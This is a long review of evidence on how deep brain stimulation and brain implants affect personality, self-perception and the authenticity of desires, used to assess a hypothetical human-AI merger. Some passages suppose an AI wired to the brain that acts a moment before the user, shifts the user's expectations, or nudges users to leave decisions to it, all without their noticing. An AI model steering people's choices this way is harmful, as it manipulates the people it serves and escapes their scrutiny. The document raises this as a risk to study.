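Most other studies gave patients a questionnaire before surgery and again some months later, without comparing them to a group that had no surgery. Wilt and colleagues list 24 results from these studies for the seven traits in a model by the psychiatrist Robert Cloninger, which include novelty-seeking, persistence and harm avoidance. Seventeen results show no change, four are mixed and three show a clear change. Chance alone would produce about one apparent change in 24 tests. Castelli and colleagues looked for signs of personality disorders and found that obsessive-compulsive and paranoid traits declined, while ten other kinds stayed the same.

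Pham and colleagues reported one of the more worrying results, from 40 patients with Parkinson's disease. *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) reports that three months after surgery the patients were more impulsive, more self-centred and less persistent, and that relatives noticed changes the patients didn't report. But three months is early, and doctors are often still adjusting the settings and drug doses then.

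Wilt and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is very little evidence that broad personality traits change, but they warn that most of the studies were so small that they could have missed all but strong effects.

*Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025) shows how hard these studies are to interpret. It compared 23 Parkinson's patients who had stimulators with 23 who took only drugs and 23 people without the disease. Everyone was tested only once, so the study could not show whether anyone's personality changed. The stimulated patients scored 23.0 on extraversion, against 27.6 for the drug group and 29.8 for the healthy group. The results section reports this difference as significant, but the discussion describes the two patient groups as having comparable personalities.

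Even if the difference is real, the operation may not have caused it. The stimulated patients had been ill for 17 years on average, about twice as long as the drug group, and had more symptoms of depression. The study could also have missed other changes, including many that a husband or wife would notice. With two groups of 23, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average person and someone more outgoing than 80 percent of people.

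A few researchers have asked patients about their goals. In studies by Kubu, Törnqvist and their colleagues, patients reported that they were better able to work, see other people and enjoy their leisure after surgery. Kubu's team also found that some of these goals became more important to patients and others less. This is the closest the questionnaires come to measuring values, but the result is ambiguous, because someone who can walk easily again may stop ranking walking as their top goal without caring about it any less.

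### What patients tell interviewers

Interviews can pick up changes that questionnaires don't cover. In an often-cited French study, Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and 18 to 24 months after. Patients had trouble with how they saw themselves and their bodies, and some said they felt like a robot. Marital conflict occurred in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working before surgery went back to work. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues, 2023), a review that summarises these findings, rates the study's quality as low.

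Schüpbach's study had no comparison group of unoperated patients, and Parkinson's disease can itself end careers and strain marriages. EARLYSTIM had a comparison group, and it found no difference in work status between the two groups after two years and a greater improvement in social functioning among the stimulated patients. Schüpbach's interviews are good evidence that people can be unhappy with their lives after a successful operation, but weaker evidence that the stimulation causes this unhappiness.

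*I miss being me* (2017), by Gilbert and colleagues, describes interviews with 17 Parkinson's patients, some of whom felt estranged from themselves after surgery. Wilt and colleagues call the findings on self-image mixed, since some patients felt theirs had improved and others felt it had worsened. In other interviews, Parkinson's patients and carers have described people becoming more fun, open and talkative, or more aggressive, selfish and quiet.

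The results depend a good deal on whom researchers interview. Mosley and colleagues picked ten patients because stimulation had given them psychiatric symptoms, and the patients and their spouses described a heavy burden. Liddle and colleagues interviewed 14 patients and 10 relatives without selecting for such problems, and all of them said stimulation had changed their lives for the better. These studies can't show how often people feel estranged.

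People with psychiatric illness more often describe the change as a return to themselves. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with stimulators for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 6 to 91 months after surgery. They asked whether the patients had changed as people, without defining what that meant. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt they had not changed, and one felt she had become less herself.

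One woman said her compulsions used to be in front, with her somewhere behind them, and that now she was in front. A man whose compulsive rituals had filled even his dreams insisted that he hadn't changed at all and that only his life had. Yet he was surprised to hear himself accept invitations, and said he needed to get used to himself.

Several people who felt more like themselves overall still found some of their experiences foreign. Nine patients thought their new assertiveness expressed who they were, but three felt it didn't fit them. Janet (a pseudonym) had lost friends because she spoke her mind, could no longer concentrate on a magazine and had become less interested in other people. She disliked some of this but thought it was probably who she really was, and that her illness had made her adapt too much to others.

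De Haan's team conclude that the patients mostly changed in how they acted towards the world, while their convictions and values stayed the same. If so, that is encouraging for value preservation. But the evidence is what 18 people said about themselves, and Janet's loss of interest in helping others looks at least close to a change in values. The researchers also chose patients for variety, partly on their therapists' advice, so the 13 out of 18 shouldn't be read as a rate.

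Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023), in *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, improved on this design by also interviewing people before surgery. They interviewed six patients and five carers before surgery and again about nine months after stimulation began, although one patient found the second interview too burdensome. Before surgery, one man worried that he might come out like Jekyll and Hyde, with different values. Afterwards he said he was the man he had been 20 years earlier. His wife mostly agreed but found him a little more self-centred, which she put down to his years of illness. Another carer described manic episodes in which the patient, who had been experimenting with the device, acted out of character.

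### How stimulation can hurry a choice

Researchers can explain how one effect of stimulation might work. Suppose someone is choosing from a menu. If one dish is clearly better, a quick decision does no harm, but if two look equally good, it is worth taking a little longer. The subthalamic nucleus helps provide this delay. Areas of the frontal cortex detect that the options conflict and signal the nucleus over a very fast connection. The nucleus then briefly inhibits action, which gives the person time to gather more evidence.

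Psychologists often describe this with a threshold. Evidence for each option builds up unevenly, and the person acts once the total for either one is high enough. In the simplest version, evidence moves towards the better option at an average rate *v*, with random noise of size *σ*. The person picks the better option if the total reaches *a* and the worse one if it reaches −*a*. The standard results are:

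- chance of picking the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*/*σ*²))
- average time to decide = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*σ*²)

If *v* and *σ* are both 1, a person with a threshold of 1 picks the better option 88 percent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time. With a threshold of 0.5, they pick the better option 73 percent of the time and take 0.23 units. Halving the threshold cuts the time by 70 percent and more than doubles the errors, without changing what the person wants.

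In *Hold your horses* (2007), Frank, Samanta and colleagues tested how stimulation affects this pause. Participants learned by trial and error how often different symbols brought a reward, then chose between pairs of them. Some pairs were easy because one symbol was much better. Others were hard because both were good, for example with an 80 and a 70 percent chance of reward. According to *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, healthy older people, unoperated patients, and operated patients with their stimulators off all slowed down for the hard pairs. With their stimulators on, the operated patients chose faster on the hard pairs than on the easy ones.

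Dopamine drugs did not affect this hurry. They impaired something else, the patients' ability to learn from choices that had turned out badly.

Patients feel much worse with the stimulator off, and might be slow for that reason. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reviews newer experiments that address this problem. In one, patients judged which way a cloud of dots was moving while the device delivered short bursts of stimulation throughout the task. Bursts between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds after the dots appeared removed the extra caution that patients normally showed on difficult trials, but bursts at other moments did not. A patient's general condition can't improve and worsen again from one trial to the next, so this is strong evidence that the current itself shortens the pause.

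The effect also occurs outside Parkinson's disease. Voon, Droux and colleagues (2016) found in *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder* that stimulation made people with obsessive-compulsive disorder decide on less evidence.

It is less clear how much this affects ordinary life. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* reports tests on 20 patients with and without each treatment. Stimulation and drugs together made them worse at holding back a response. Neither treatment affected how much evidence they collected in an unhurried task, or how strongly they preferred a small reward now to a larger one later. Herz and colleagues give the example of a patient who gets up from a chair too quickly despite poor balance, which is dangerous but hardly a change in personality. Still, a merged person whose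 device helped them decide faster could also act too quickly, and so less in line with their values, even if the values themselves had not changed.

### Impulse control, apathy and mania

Impulse-control disorders, which include compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour, mostly improve after surgery, even though stimulation shortens deliberation. Up to about a quarter of Parkinson's patients on medication have one. According to Herz and colleagues, the disorders seem to come mainly from dopamine drugs, which make patients give more weight to possible gains than to possible losses. Stimulation doesn't appear to change that balance, and it lets doctors lower the drug dose.

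The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* cites a study of 217 patients who had stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Before surgery, 23 had an impulse-control disorder. A year after surgery, 22 of them were free of it, but eight patients had developed a new one. The total fell from 23 to about 9, or from 11 to 4 percent. People who had no such disorder before surgery still had about a 4 percent risk of developing one.

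Milder changes are more common and can be for better or worse. In the 55 patients studied in *Predictors of short-term impulsive and compulsive behaviour after subthalamic stimulation*, impulsive and compulsive behaviour was clearly worse in 27 percent after six months and clearly better in 29 percent, so the average changed very little. A 2026 review, *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, describes a year-long comparison between patients who had surgery and patients who did not. The groups showed no lasting difference in the severity of impulse-control disorders, and lower drug doses explained most of the early improvement after surgery.

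Apathy can increase after surgery, since it may appear when dopamine drugs are withdrawn. *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms* reports that 34 of 63 patients followed by Thobois and colleagues became apathetic in the first months after surgery. Thobois's team blamed the rapid withdrawal of the drugs, although that doesn't account for every case. The 54 percent rate is less alarming given that about 40 percent of people with Parkinson's disease have apathy anyway, and in EARLYSTIM apathy was no worse with stimulation after two years. Perhaps the EARLYSTIM doctors lowered the drugs more gently, or perhaps much early apathy passes. Parkinson's News Today's *Deep Brain Stimulation Improves Some Parkinson’s Symptoms* reported that in a group followed for an average of six years, most impulse-control problems had declined but apathy had increased. The disease itself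 may be partly responsible after that long.

The data on mania are weaker. A 2006 review by Temel and colleagues reported mania or its milder form, hypomania, in about 4 percent of patients with subthalamic stimulation. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (Torres Díaz, Ayerbe Gracia and colleagues, 2025) also describes hypomania after stimulation of the psychiatric targets, especially the internal capsule and nucleus accumbens, but gives no rate. It says the hypomania usually passes and can sometimes be reversed by changing the settings. A few cases have been severe, including a Dutch Parkinson's patient whose mania returned whenever his stimulator controlled his movements well.

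### Separating the causes

The table sets out the four main explanations for a change in behaviour after surgery, and a way to test each.

| Possible cause | Likely effects | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Hastier choices, raised mood, stronger libido | Change the settings or stimulate in short bursts |
| Lower drug dose | Less gambling and similar behaviour, more apathy | Compare patients whose doses fell by different amounts |
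| Disease progression | More apathy, depression and loss of mental ability | Follow similar patients who have no surgery |
| Adjustment to recovery | More confidence and independence, new conflicts at home | Compare with people who recovered in another way |

A single patient can sometimes provide a fairly good test of whether stimulation itself caused a change. One woman in de Haan's study wanted sex all the time, and felt as if someone else were standing next to her and having these desires. Her therapist changed the settings and she felt like herself again. Recovery and drug withdrawal can't easily explain a change that disappears when someone adjusts the current. Changing the settings is less useful for testing the slower effects of stimulation.

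The effects of stimulation are hardest to separate from those of recovery. De Haan's patients also had cognitive behavioural therapy, and the researchers suspect that any treatment that greatly reduced their anxiety might have had many of the same effects. Expectations can also matter. The researchers describe a depression trial in which 3 of 15 patients responded to active stimulation and 2 of 14 responded to a device that delivered none. Some of the changes patients attribute to stimulation may come from hope, attention and the end of a long illness.

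### The dispute over the evidence

In 2018 Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued that the claim of personality change had become a "bubble". They had searched more than 1,500 publications and found that philosophers and ethicists often wrote as if stimulation changed personality, identity or autonomy, while few researchers had studied this in patients. Many papers relied on the same few cases. Gilbert had himself interviewed people who felt estranged, and he didn't deny their experiences. He and his colleagues objected to treating such reports as an established general effect, and they asked for better ways to measure these changes.

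Pugh and colleagues replied that claims of personality change after deep brain stimulation were exaggerated but not baseless. Kubu and colleagues responded in 2019 that teams combining clinicians, psychologists and ethicists should study the question. The review by Wilt and colleagues, which Kubu co-wrote, recommends larger trials and asking patients which of their characteristics they value.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a personality change, so the same patient interviews can support either a yes or a no. Synofzik and Schlaepfer's 2008 definition of personality, which de Haan's team discuss, includes even basic states of movement and sensation. By that definition, every successful treatment for tremor changes personality. Witt and colleagues say that a person changes only when there is a change in attitudes that many of their other attitudes depend on. Almost none of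 the patients de Haan's team interviewed described anything like that.

There is also disagreement about the burden of proof. Torres Díaz and colleagues hold that most such effects are rare, temporary and reversible, and that no clear evidence shows stimulation altering personality beyond a return to how the person was before the illness. This may well be true of most patients. But obsessive-compulsive disorder often begins in childhood, so many patients have never been adults without it, and nobody can check whether stimulation returned them to an earlier personality. When studies are too small to detect moderate changes, failing to find them is weak evidence that they don't occur.

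Gilbert and his co-authors seem right that philosophers claimed too much. But their criticism doesn't support the claim that personality is safe from stimulation. It also doesn't weaken the evidence from the burst experiments, because those show that current directly affects how people choose.

### What is common, rare and unknown

Changes in mood, energy and assertiveness are common after deep brain stimulation. People with subthalamic stimulation also often make hastier choices in laboratory tests. Many patients need time to get used to how they have changed, even when they like the result. Apathy is common in the months after doctors reduce dopamine drugs. People treated for psychiatric illness seem to feel restored more often than estranged from themselves.

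New impulse-control disorders and mania probably each affect a few percent of patients, though they can do great harm. A complete change of character appears to be rare, and no good study suggests that stimulation regularly gives people a new set of convictions.

Researchers don't yet know whether deep brain stimulation causes small or moderate changes in traits, or what effect decades of stimulation have. They know least about its effect on values. Wilt and colleagues found no randomised trial that asked stimulated and unstimulated patients what mattered most to them, and again a year or two later.

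## Would a changed person notice?

In Tim Urban's picture of a successful merger, an answer from the AI feels like the person's own thought. That feeling may not show that the person's values are intact, so asking the merged person may not be a reliable check. Research on deep brain stimulation already relies heavily on patients' own accounts. But studies that put the same questions to patients' relatives, or that stimulated people's brains and asked them to explain what they then did, give good reason to doubt that people can always tell when a device has changed them.

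### What patients and relatives report

In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 Parkinson's patients with stimulators, and one close relative of each, whether each of 44 descriptions in a standard personality questionnaire applied to the patient more, less or about the same since treatment began. The researchers added up the answers for five broad traits.

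Patients and relatives disagreed significantly about one trait, agreeableness, which covers trust, helpfulness and sympathy. Eight patients thought theirs had risen, while relatives were more likely to report a fall. The paper gives the number of relatives who saw a fall as four in the abstract and seven in the results. Seven is almost certainly right, because the results also give the percentage as 41.2, which is 7 out of 17. The paper's discussion also wrongly reports that quality of life fell for 71 percent of the stimulated patients. Its data show a fall for six of the 17 by the patients' account and seven by the relatives'.

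The disagreement could be a fluke. Chance alone would produce one that large in about 8 of every 1,000 comparisons, but the researchers made ten comparisons, covering five traits in these patients and in 15 others who received their Parkinson's drug through a pump. If the comparisons were independent and no real disagreement existed, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 8 percent. Half the stimulated patients had also had their devices for four years or more, so memories of what they were like before may be unreliable.

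Patients and relatives mostly agreed about the other traits, including unflattering changes. Twelve patients and 13 relatives said the patient had become less outgoing, and 11 patients and 14 relatives said the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. The pump patients and their relatives also often reported more anxiety and less self-discipline, which suggests the illness may explain much of these changes. Whatever the cause, many patients had noticed them.

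*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Pham, Solbakk and colleagues, 2015) used a better design, with questionnaires before surgery as well as after. Relatives noticed that patients had become less inclined to think before acting, a change the patients didn't report. But the researchers introduced the questionnaire that measured this late, so only 20 of the 40 patients and 17 relatives completed it both times. The change was clear in the relatives' ratings and unclear in the patients', but the difference between the two sets of ratings wasn't significant, so the study doesn't establish that patients and relatives disagreed.

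*Impulsivity in Parkinson's disease patients treated with subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation* (Pham, Skogseid and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up one year after surgery, makes the disagreement between patients and relatives look even smaller. Relatives' ratings of the patients' lack of forethought had risen by 1.9 points and the patients' own ratings by 1.0, but neither rise was statistically significant. The patients did report becoming less persistent, by about half a standard deviation, so they could notice at least one unwelcome change in themselves.

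Lewis and colleagues asked about personality change more directly in *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation* (2015). Pham and colleagues report that 6 of 27 patients in that study perceived a change after a year, compared with 10 of 23 caregivers. The study's questionnaires did not adequately capture the changes they described. The difference between patients and caregivers is the best sign that relatives notice more than patients do, though the groups are small enough for chance to explain it.

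*Triple perspective* (Mellace, Mameli and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement. Six months after surgery, 25 patients rated their psychological improvement at 6.4 out of 10 on average. Caregivers gave 6.1 and neurologists 5.9, without seeing the patients' answers. But a patient and his wife can agree that he is much better and still disagree about whether he has become more selfish. The clinic had also screened out people with cognitive deficits, who might have judged themselves less accurately.

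Relatives may well notice somewhat more change than patients do, then, but nobody has shown a large or regular gap.

### Why either side can be wrong

Patients know things nobody else can, such as whether a new interest feels forced. But they have to judge the change with the same brain the device is stimulating. De Haan and colleagues point to mania as a case where stimulation can make the patient's view unreliable. A manic person often feels wonderful and sees nothing to correct.

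To notice a slow change, a patient has to compare their present self with a memory of their former self, and people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their current ones than they were. Patients who chose brain surgery also understandably want to believe that it went well.

Relatives aren't receiving stimulation themselves, and they may have known the patient for 40 years. But they see only behaviour and have to guess at the reasons for it. If a woman stops phoning her sister, her husband can't tell directly whether she has stopped caring or has finally admitted that the calls upset her. He may also be exhausted from years of looking after her, or have read that stimulation changes personality and be watching for signs of it.

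When the two disagree, asking for a fuller explanation may not help. De Haan's team discuss a theory that people stay themselves as long as they can fit a change into a coherent story about their lives. They object that "this is a side effect" and "this is who I really am" can both be coherent stories about the same change. A person can sincerely tell either one.

### Urges and invented reasons

The clearest demonstrations come from experiments that switch a current on and off while people describe what they are doing. José Delgado, a Yale physiologist, described one in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). When he stimulated a patient's internal capsule, a bundle of fibres deep in the brain, the patient turned their head and moved slowly from side to side as though looking for something. Delgado repeated this six times over two days. The patient thought the movements were spontaneous and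 always gave a sensible reason for them, such as looking for slippers or having heard a noise.

The patient may have been making up reasons for movements the current had caused. Delgado also thought the current might have made the patient hear something like a noise, and that the patient then really looked for its source. In that case the explanation was honest and partly correct, although the patient still didn't know that an electrode had started the search.

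Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported a similar case in *Electric current stimulates laughter* (1998). A 16-year-old girl with epilepsy laughed and felt amused whenever they stimulated a small area of her left frontal lobe. She gave a different reason each time, depending on what was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse or the people standing around the room.

People don't always see the effects of stimulation as their own. Another of Delgado's patients tried to keep his fingers straight while stimulation closed his hand, failed, and said the doctor's electricity was stronger than his will. The difference may be that stimulation moved his hand against an intention he already had, while the girl's laughter came with a matching feeling.

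Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during brain surgery (*Movement intention after parietal cortex stimulation in humans*, 2009). Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients feel an intention to move a hand, arm or foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed that they had done so, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move, but they firmly denied having moved. Brain stimulation can therefore make people wrong about whether they have acted.

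These were brief urges to make simple movements, in people who knew that a surgeon was stimulating their brains. A few seconds of wanting to lift an arm is very different from a change in what someone cares about.

In *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation of the human cingulate gyrus*, Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2013) describe an effect a little closer to a change in values. They stimulated part of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, in two people with epilepsy. Both felt that a challenge was coming and that they were determined to get through it. One compared it to driving into a storm. Pretending to stimulate had no such effect. Determination affects which of their goals people pursue and for how long, so a device that strengthened it at chosen moments could change the course of someone's life without giving them a new goal. But the experiment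 can't show that this would happen, because it involved only two patients and the feeling lasted only as long as the current.

People without electrodes also invent reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give some of them the face they had turned down. Participants missed most of the swaps, and many explained why they had preferred the face they were now holding. If people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, a merged person's ability to explain a choice is weak evidence that the choice began with them.

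### Feeling in control of a brain-computer interface

People with BCIs often have a strong sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who causes an action, even though software stands between their brain activity and the result. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) discusses Kögel and colleagues' interviews with nine users. One woman stopped saying that she was moving the robotic arm and began to say "I moved my arm". When the system carried out a wrong command, another user got cross with herself for not concentrating.

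Zhao and Lin take such self-blame as a sign that the technology has become part of how the person acts. The self-blame also shows how someone could take responsibility for an error that was not theirs, since a lapse of concentration and a software error may feel the same to them. Zhao and Lin also cite work by Vlek and colleagues suggesting that BCI users can have an illusion of control.

According to one influential theory, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match closely, the person feels that they did it. Andrea Serino and colleagues tested this idea in *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (2022), with a paralysed man whose implant decoded his intended movements. He felt more in control when the feedback they gave him agreed with the decoded command than when it conflicted. This is reassuring about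 today's BCIs, since it means a user can often feel when the machine has done the wrong thing.

The theory that an act feels like one's own when its result matches what one expected is less reassuring about a merger. Suppose an AI learns to predict what its user is about to choose and acts a moment earlier. The result matches what the user expected, so by this theory the act should feel like the user's own. If the AI also has write access to the brain and shifts what the user expects, the user's choices can change while the match stays just as good.

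Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) similarly argue that an AI connected to a BCI could steer a choice within milliseconds, before the user was aware of any influence, and that users can't observe how the system interprets their brain signals. They don't report an experiment in which an AI steered a choice this way. The BCI studies, which are about controlling arms and cursors, show that people can be mistaken about who caused a movement. They don't show how often people would be mistaken about where a lasting desire came from.

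### The woman who became one with her implant

The best-documented case of someone feeling merged with a computer is Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy. According to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*, doctors diagnosed her at three. Her seizures were violent and unpredictable, and she rarely left the house. In 2010, at age 49, she joined a trial of an experimental implant from the company NeuroVista.

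The trial had 15 participants. Electrodes inside the skull recorded brain activity, and a small computer warned the user when it detected patterns that suggested a seizure was coming. When Leggett got a warning, she took clonazepam, a drug that prevents seizures. She had about three seizures a month before the two-year trial and none during it.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years with a woman who had a brain implant. She said she could drive, see people and make better decisions, and she came to regard the implant as part of herself.

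NeuroVista failed to find investors and went bankrupt. The battery was designed to last only three years, and the company wanted the implants removed. Leggett objected and tried to buy hers, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last participant to give up the device. After surgeons removed it, her seizures came back. She grieved for it, felt that she was always leaving something behind, and lost the confidence she had gained. She still felt the loss in 2023, when she was 62.

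Some later accounts say that she sued to keep the implant. Neither the case report's abstract nor the Miami Herald's long account, which quotes the report extensively, mentions a lawsuit. They say she resisted, offered money and eventually gave in. Gilbert and his co-authors call the removal potential evidence that someone infringed her rights, and the claim that she sued may have come from that wording.

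An earlier paper from the same research, *Embodiment and Estrangement*, describes interviews with six people from the trial. It quotes a woman it calls Patient 6, who said of the device that "it became me" and that with it she had found herself. Some of her other remarks match Leggett's almost word for word, so she is very probably the same person, and the two papers shouldn't count as two cases. Patient 3, who had the same kind of implant, felt estranged. The other four did not report a changed sense of self, according to *Narrative Devices*, a philosophical paper which argues that the interviewers took too narrow a view of how information from such a device can affect identity.

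Leggett's implant could only read her brain signals, and she decided for herself to take each pill. A person can therefore feel deeply merged with a device that never directly changes their brain signals. Leggett said the implant had changed who she was, but the changes she described were in her confidence, sleep, stress and decisions. The simplest explanation is that she could finally do things she had long wanted to do. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured her values before and after she got the implant.

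After the implant was gone, she still thought life with it had been better, and the device could no longer be influencing her answer. A merged person would not have this check. Her later judgment is imperfect evidence, because she had also lost her protection from seizures and would have missed the implant for that reason alone, but it is stronger evidence than anything she said while she had the implant.

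In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) ask whether the implant was part of her mind. According to Zhao and Lin, Cassinadri and Ienca conclude that it met the usual conditions, because it was permanently connected to her and she trusted and depended on it. Even if they are right, parts of a mind don't always serve the person's values, as with a compulsion to wash one's hands for six hours a day.

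### How much a merged person's word is worth

Feeling at one with a device and keeping one's values can each occur without the other. The examples in the table are Leggett, Delgado's patient and two of the people with obsessive-compulsive disorder whom de Haan's team interviewed. What these four people wanted before treatment is partly inferred.

| | Felt like the person's own | Felt foreign or unfamiliar |
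|---|---|---|
| Fitted what the person already wanted | Leggett going out and seeing people | A man surprised to hear himself accept invitations |
| Came from the current | Delgado's patient searching the room | A woman whose constant desire for sex felt like someone else's |

A rough calculation with invented percentages shows how little a contented report can prove. Suppose 90 percent of merged people with intact values would say they feel like themselves, and so would 80 percent of those whose values have drifted. If someone thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, hearing a merged person say this should raise their probability of intact values from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent. Hearing that something feels wrong should raise their probability of drift from 50 to about 67 percent. Whenever most people in both groups would say they feel like themselves, a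 complaint is stronger evidence of drift than reassurance is of intact values.

This is why patients who felt estranged are useful to researchers. A device that removed that feeling could be more dangerous than one that left it intact. The woman with the unwanted desires got help because she found them strange. If the stimulation had also made them feel natural, she might never have mentioned them to her therapist.

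### When relatives mistake recovery for damage

Defenders of merger can fairly reply that outsiders also make mistakes. A man with Parkinson's might let his wife choose every holiday for ten years because travelling frightens him. After surgery he insists on choosing. She finds him selfish, and he says he is himself again. If she married him after he fell ill, she never knew him as he was before and could mistake his old character for a change caused by the surgery.

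There is some evidence for this reply. Cavallieri and colleagues summarise a 2020 study in which Thomson's team interviewed 11 Parkinson's patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after. Some felt that stimulation had restored the person the patient used to be, and the personality changes were most pronounced in patients whose disease had progressed. Schüpbach's team, who found so much conflict between couples, suggest that trouble at home can follow from a treatment that has worked. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, they called for help in coping with the "sudden changes in their existence" that follow successful surgery.

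The reply is a good reason not to give relatives the final say, but it doesn't make the patient's account more reliable, because a person whose values had drifted might also say they had recovered. It has less force for healthy people who merge with an AI, since they would have no illness to recover from. They might still say that the AI had released their true selves, but nobody could check this by comparing them with how they were before an illness.

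Researchers can fix the standard in advance instead of choosing whom to believe. For *A patient centered perspective on changes in personal characteristics*, researchers recruited 52 Parkinson's patients with their care partners, identified the three characteristics each patient most feared losing, and rated them on a scale from 0 to 10. Such a standard at least comes from the patient before the device could influence them, though it leaves open whether the earlier preferences should always take priority. Researchers can also change the device's settings without telling the patient or the family when, and see whether both notice. For a person merged with AI, this would mean regularly pausing the AI's influence on the brain, and the person would have to be able to function during the pause.

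Asking people, or those close to them, whether they have changed does not work well for small changes. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, point out that psychological effects are hard to identify and that some become apparent only at scale. If an AI made each of a million users slightly more willing to leave decisions to it, they might all feel unchanged, and their spouses might agree. Only a comparison with similar people without the AI link would reveal the change.

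## Whose preferences does a stimulated person act on?

*Manipulation of mental competence*, a Dutch case report (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004), describes a 62-year-old man whose treatment for severe Parkinson's disease had made him manic. He had received stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus for three years. It gave him acceptable control of his movements, but he behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance and ran up serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug didn't help, and his doctors judged him incapable of making his own decisions. When they changed the stimulation settings, his mood and judgment returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed, and they found no setting that avoided both problems.

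One patient had to choose between living in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed but bedridden, and living on a long-stay psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but able to move around and look after himself. His doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent to decide in that state. He chose stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

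With the stimulator on, the man wanted things that he probably would not have wanted with it off, and acting on some of those wishes put him in debt. An AI serving him would need a way to determine which wishes to treat as his. Cases this severe are rare, but anyone designing a merger would face the same problem.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a gentler case. Mr. B., aged 59, had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006 surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward. Within six months his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

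Mr. B. had never cared much about music, and for decades he had preferred the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs, listened to almost nothing else for years and never tired of them. Whenever his stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

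The timing suggests that the current sustained the new taste. But the evidence comes from one patient, and from flat batteries and accidents rather than a test in which he didn't know whether the device was on. Mantione and colleagues also consider a less direct explanation, that he had become more confident and the songs suited him. Either way, the change seems to have done no harm, so a good theory of which desires are a person's own should treat Mr. B. differently from the Dutch patient, or explain why not.

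### Desires a person endorses

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a desire is someone's own when they want it to guide what they do. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but hates the craving. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) compares this addict to an elderly man who became aggressively hypersexual after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Once he had satisfied an urge, he was his normal self again, and he admitted that he didn't want the urges and couldn't control them. By Frankfurt's test the urges weren't his, and few people would disagree.

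Mr. B. seems to pass the test easily, since he was happy to be a Johnny Cash fan. But he was being stimulated when he approved of the new taste, and he thought of himself as a new and improved Mr. B. When the stimulation stopped, he went back to the Rolling Stones, apparently without giving it any thought.

The Dutch patient's case is harder. While off stimulation he wanted the stimulator on, but that doesn't mean he endorsed what he would want once he was manic. He seems to have accepted the mania so that he could move. Once the stimulator was on, he had such a high opinion of himself that he would probably have endorsed his own plans wholeheartedly.

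Frankfurt's test works well when stimulation creates an urge but doesn't change the attitudes the person uses to judge it. If a device changed both together, the person would endorse every new desire, and the test would not reveal a problem. This second possibility is the main concern with a merged AI.

### The true self

Another common view is that everyone has a deep and fairly stable self, and that a desire is authentic if it fits that self. By this standard, Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash seems inauthentic, because he had been loyal to other music for 40 years. But he had also been ill since he was about 13, so the taste could just as well have been part of his deep self all along, suppressed by the illness. It's hard to think of an observation that would decide between these accounts.

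The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer discussed the Dutch patient in similar terms in 2013. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, quotes her suggestion that he may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic when stimulated and found his unstimulated life alienating. On this reading, mania might have been part of what he wanted, or at least not much of a sacrifice. Richter objects that this is speculation, because no testimony from the patient supports it. The objection seems fair, since a man might well choose a psychiatric ward simply because he dreads spending the rest of his life in bed.

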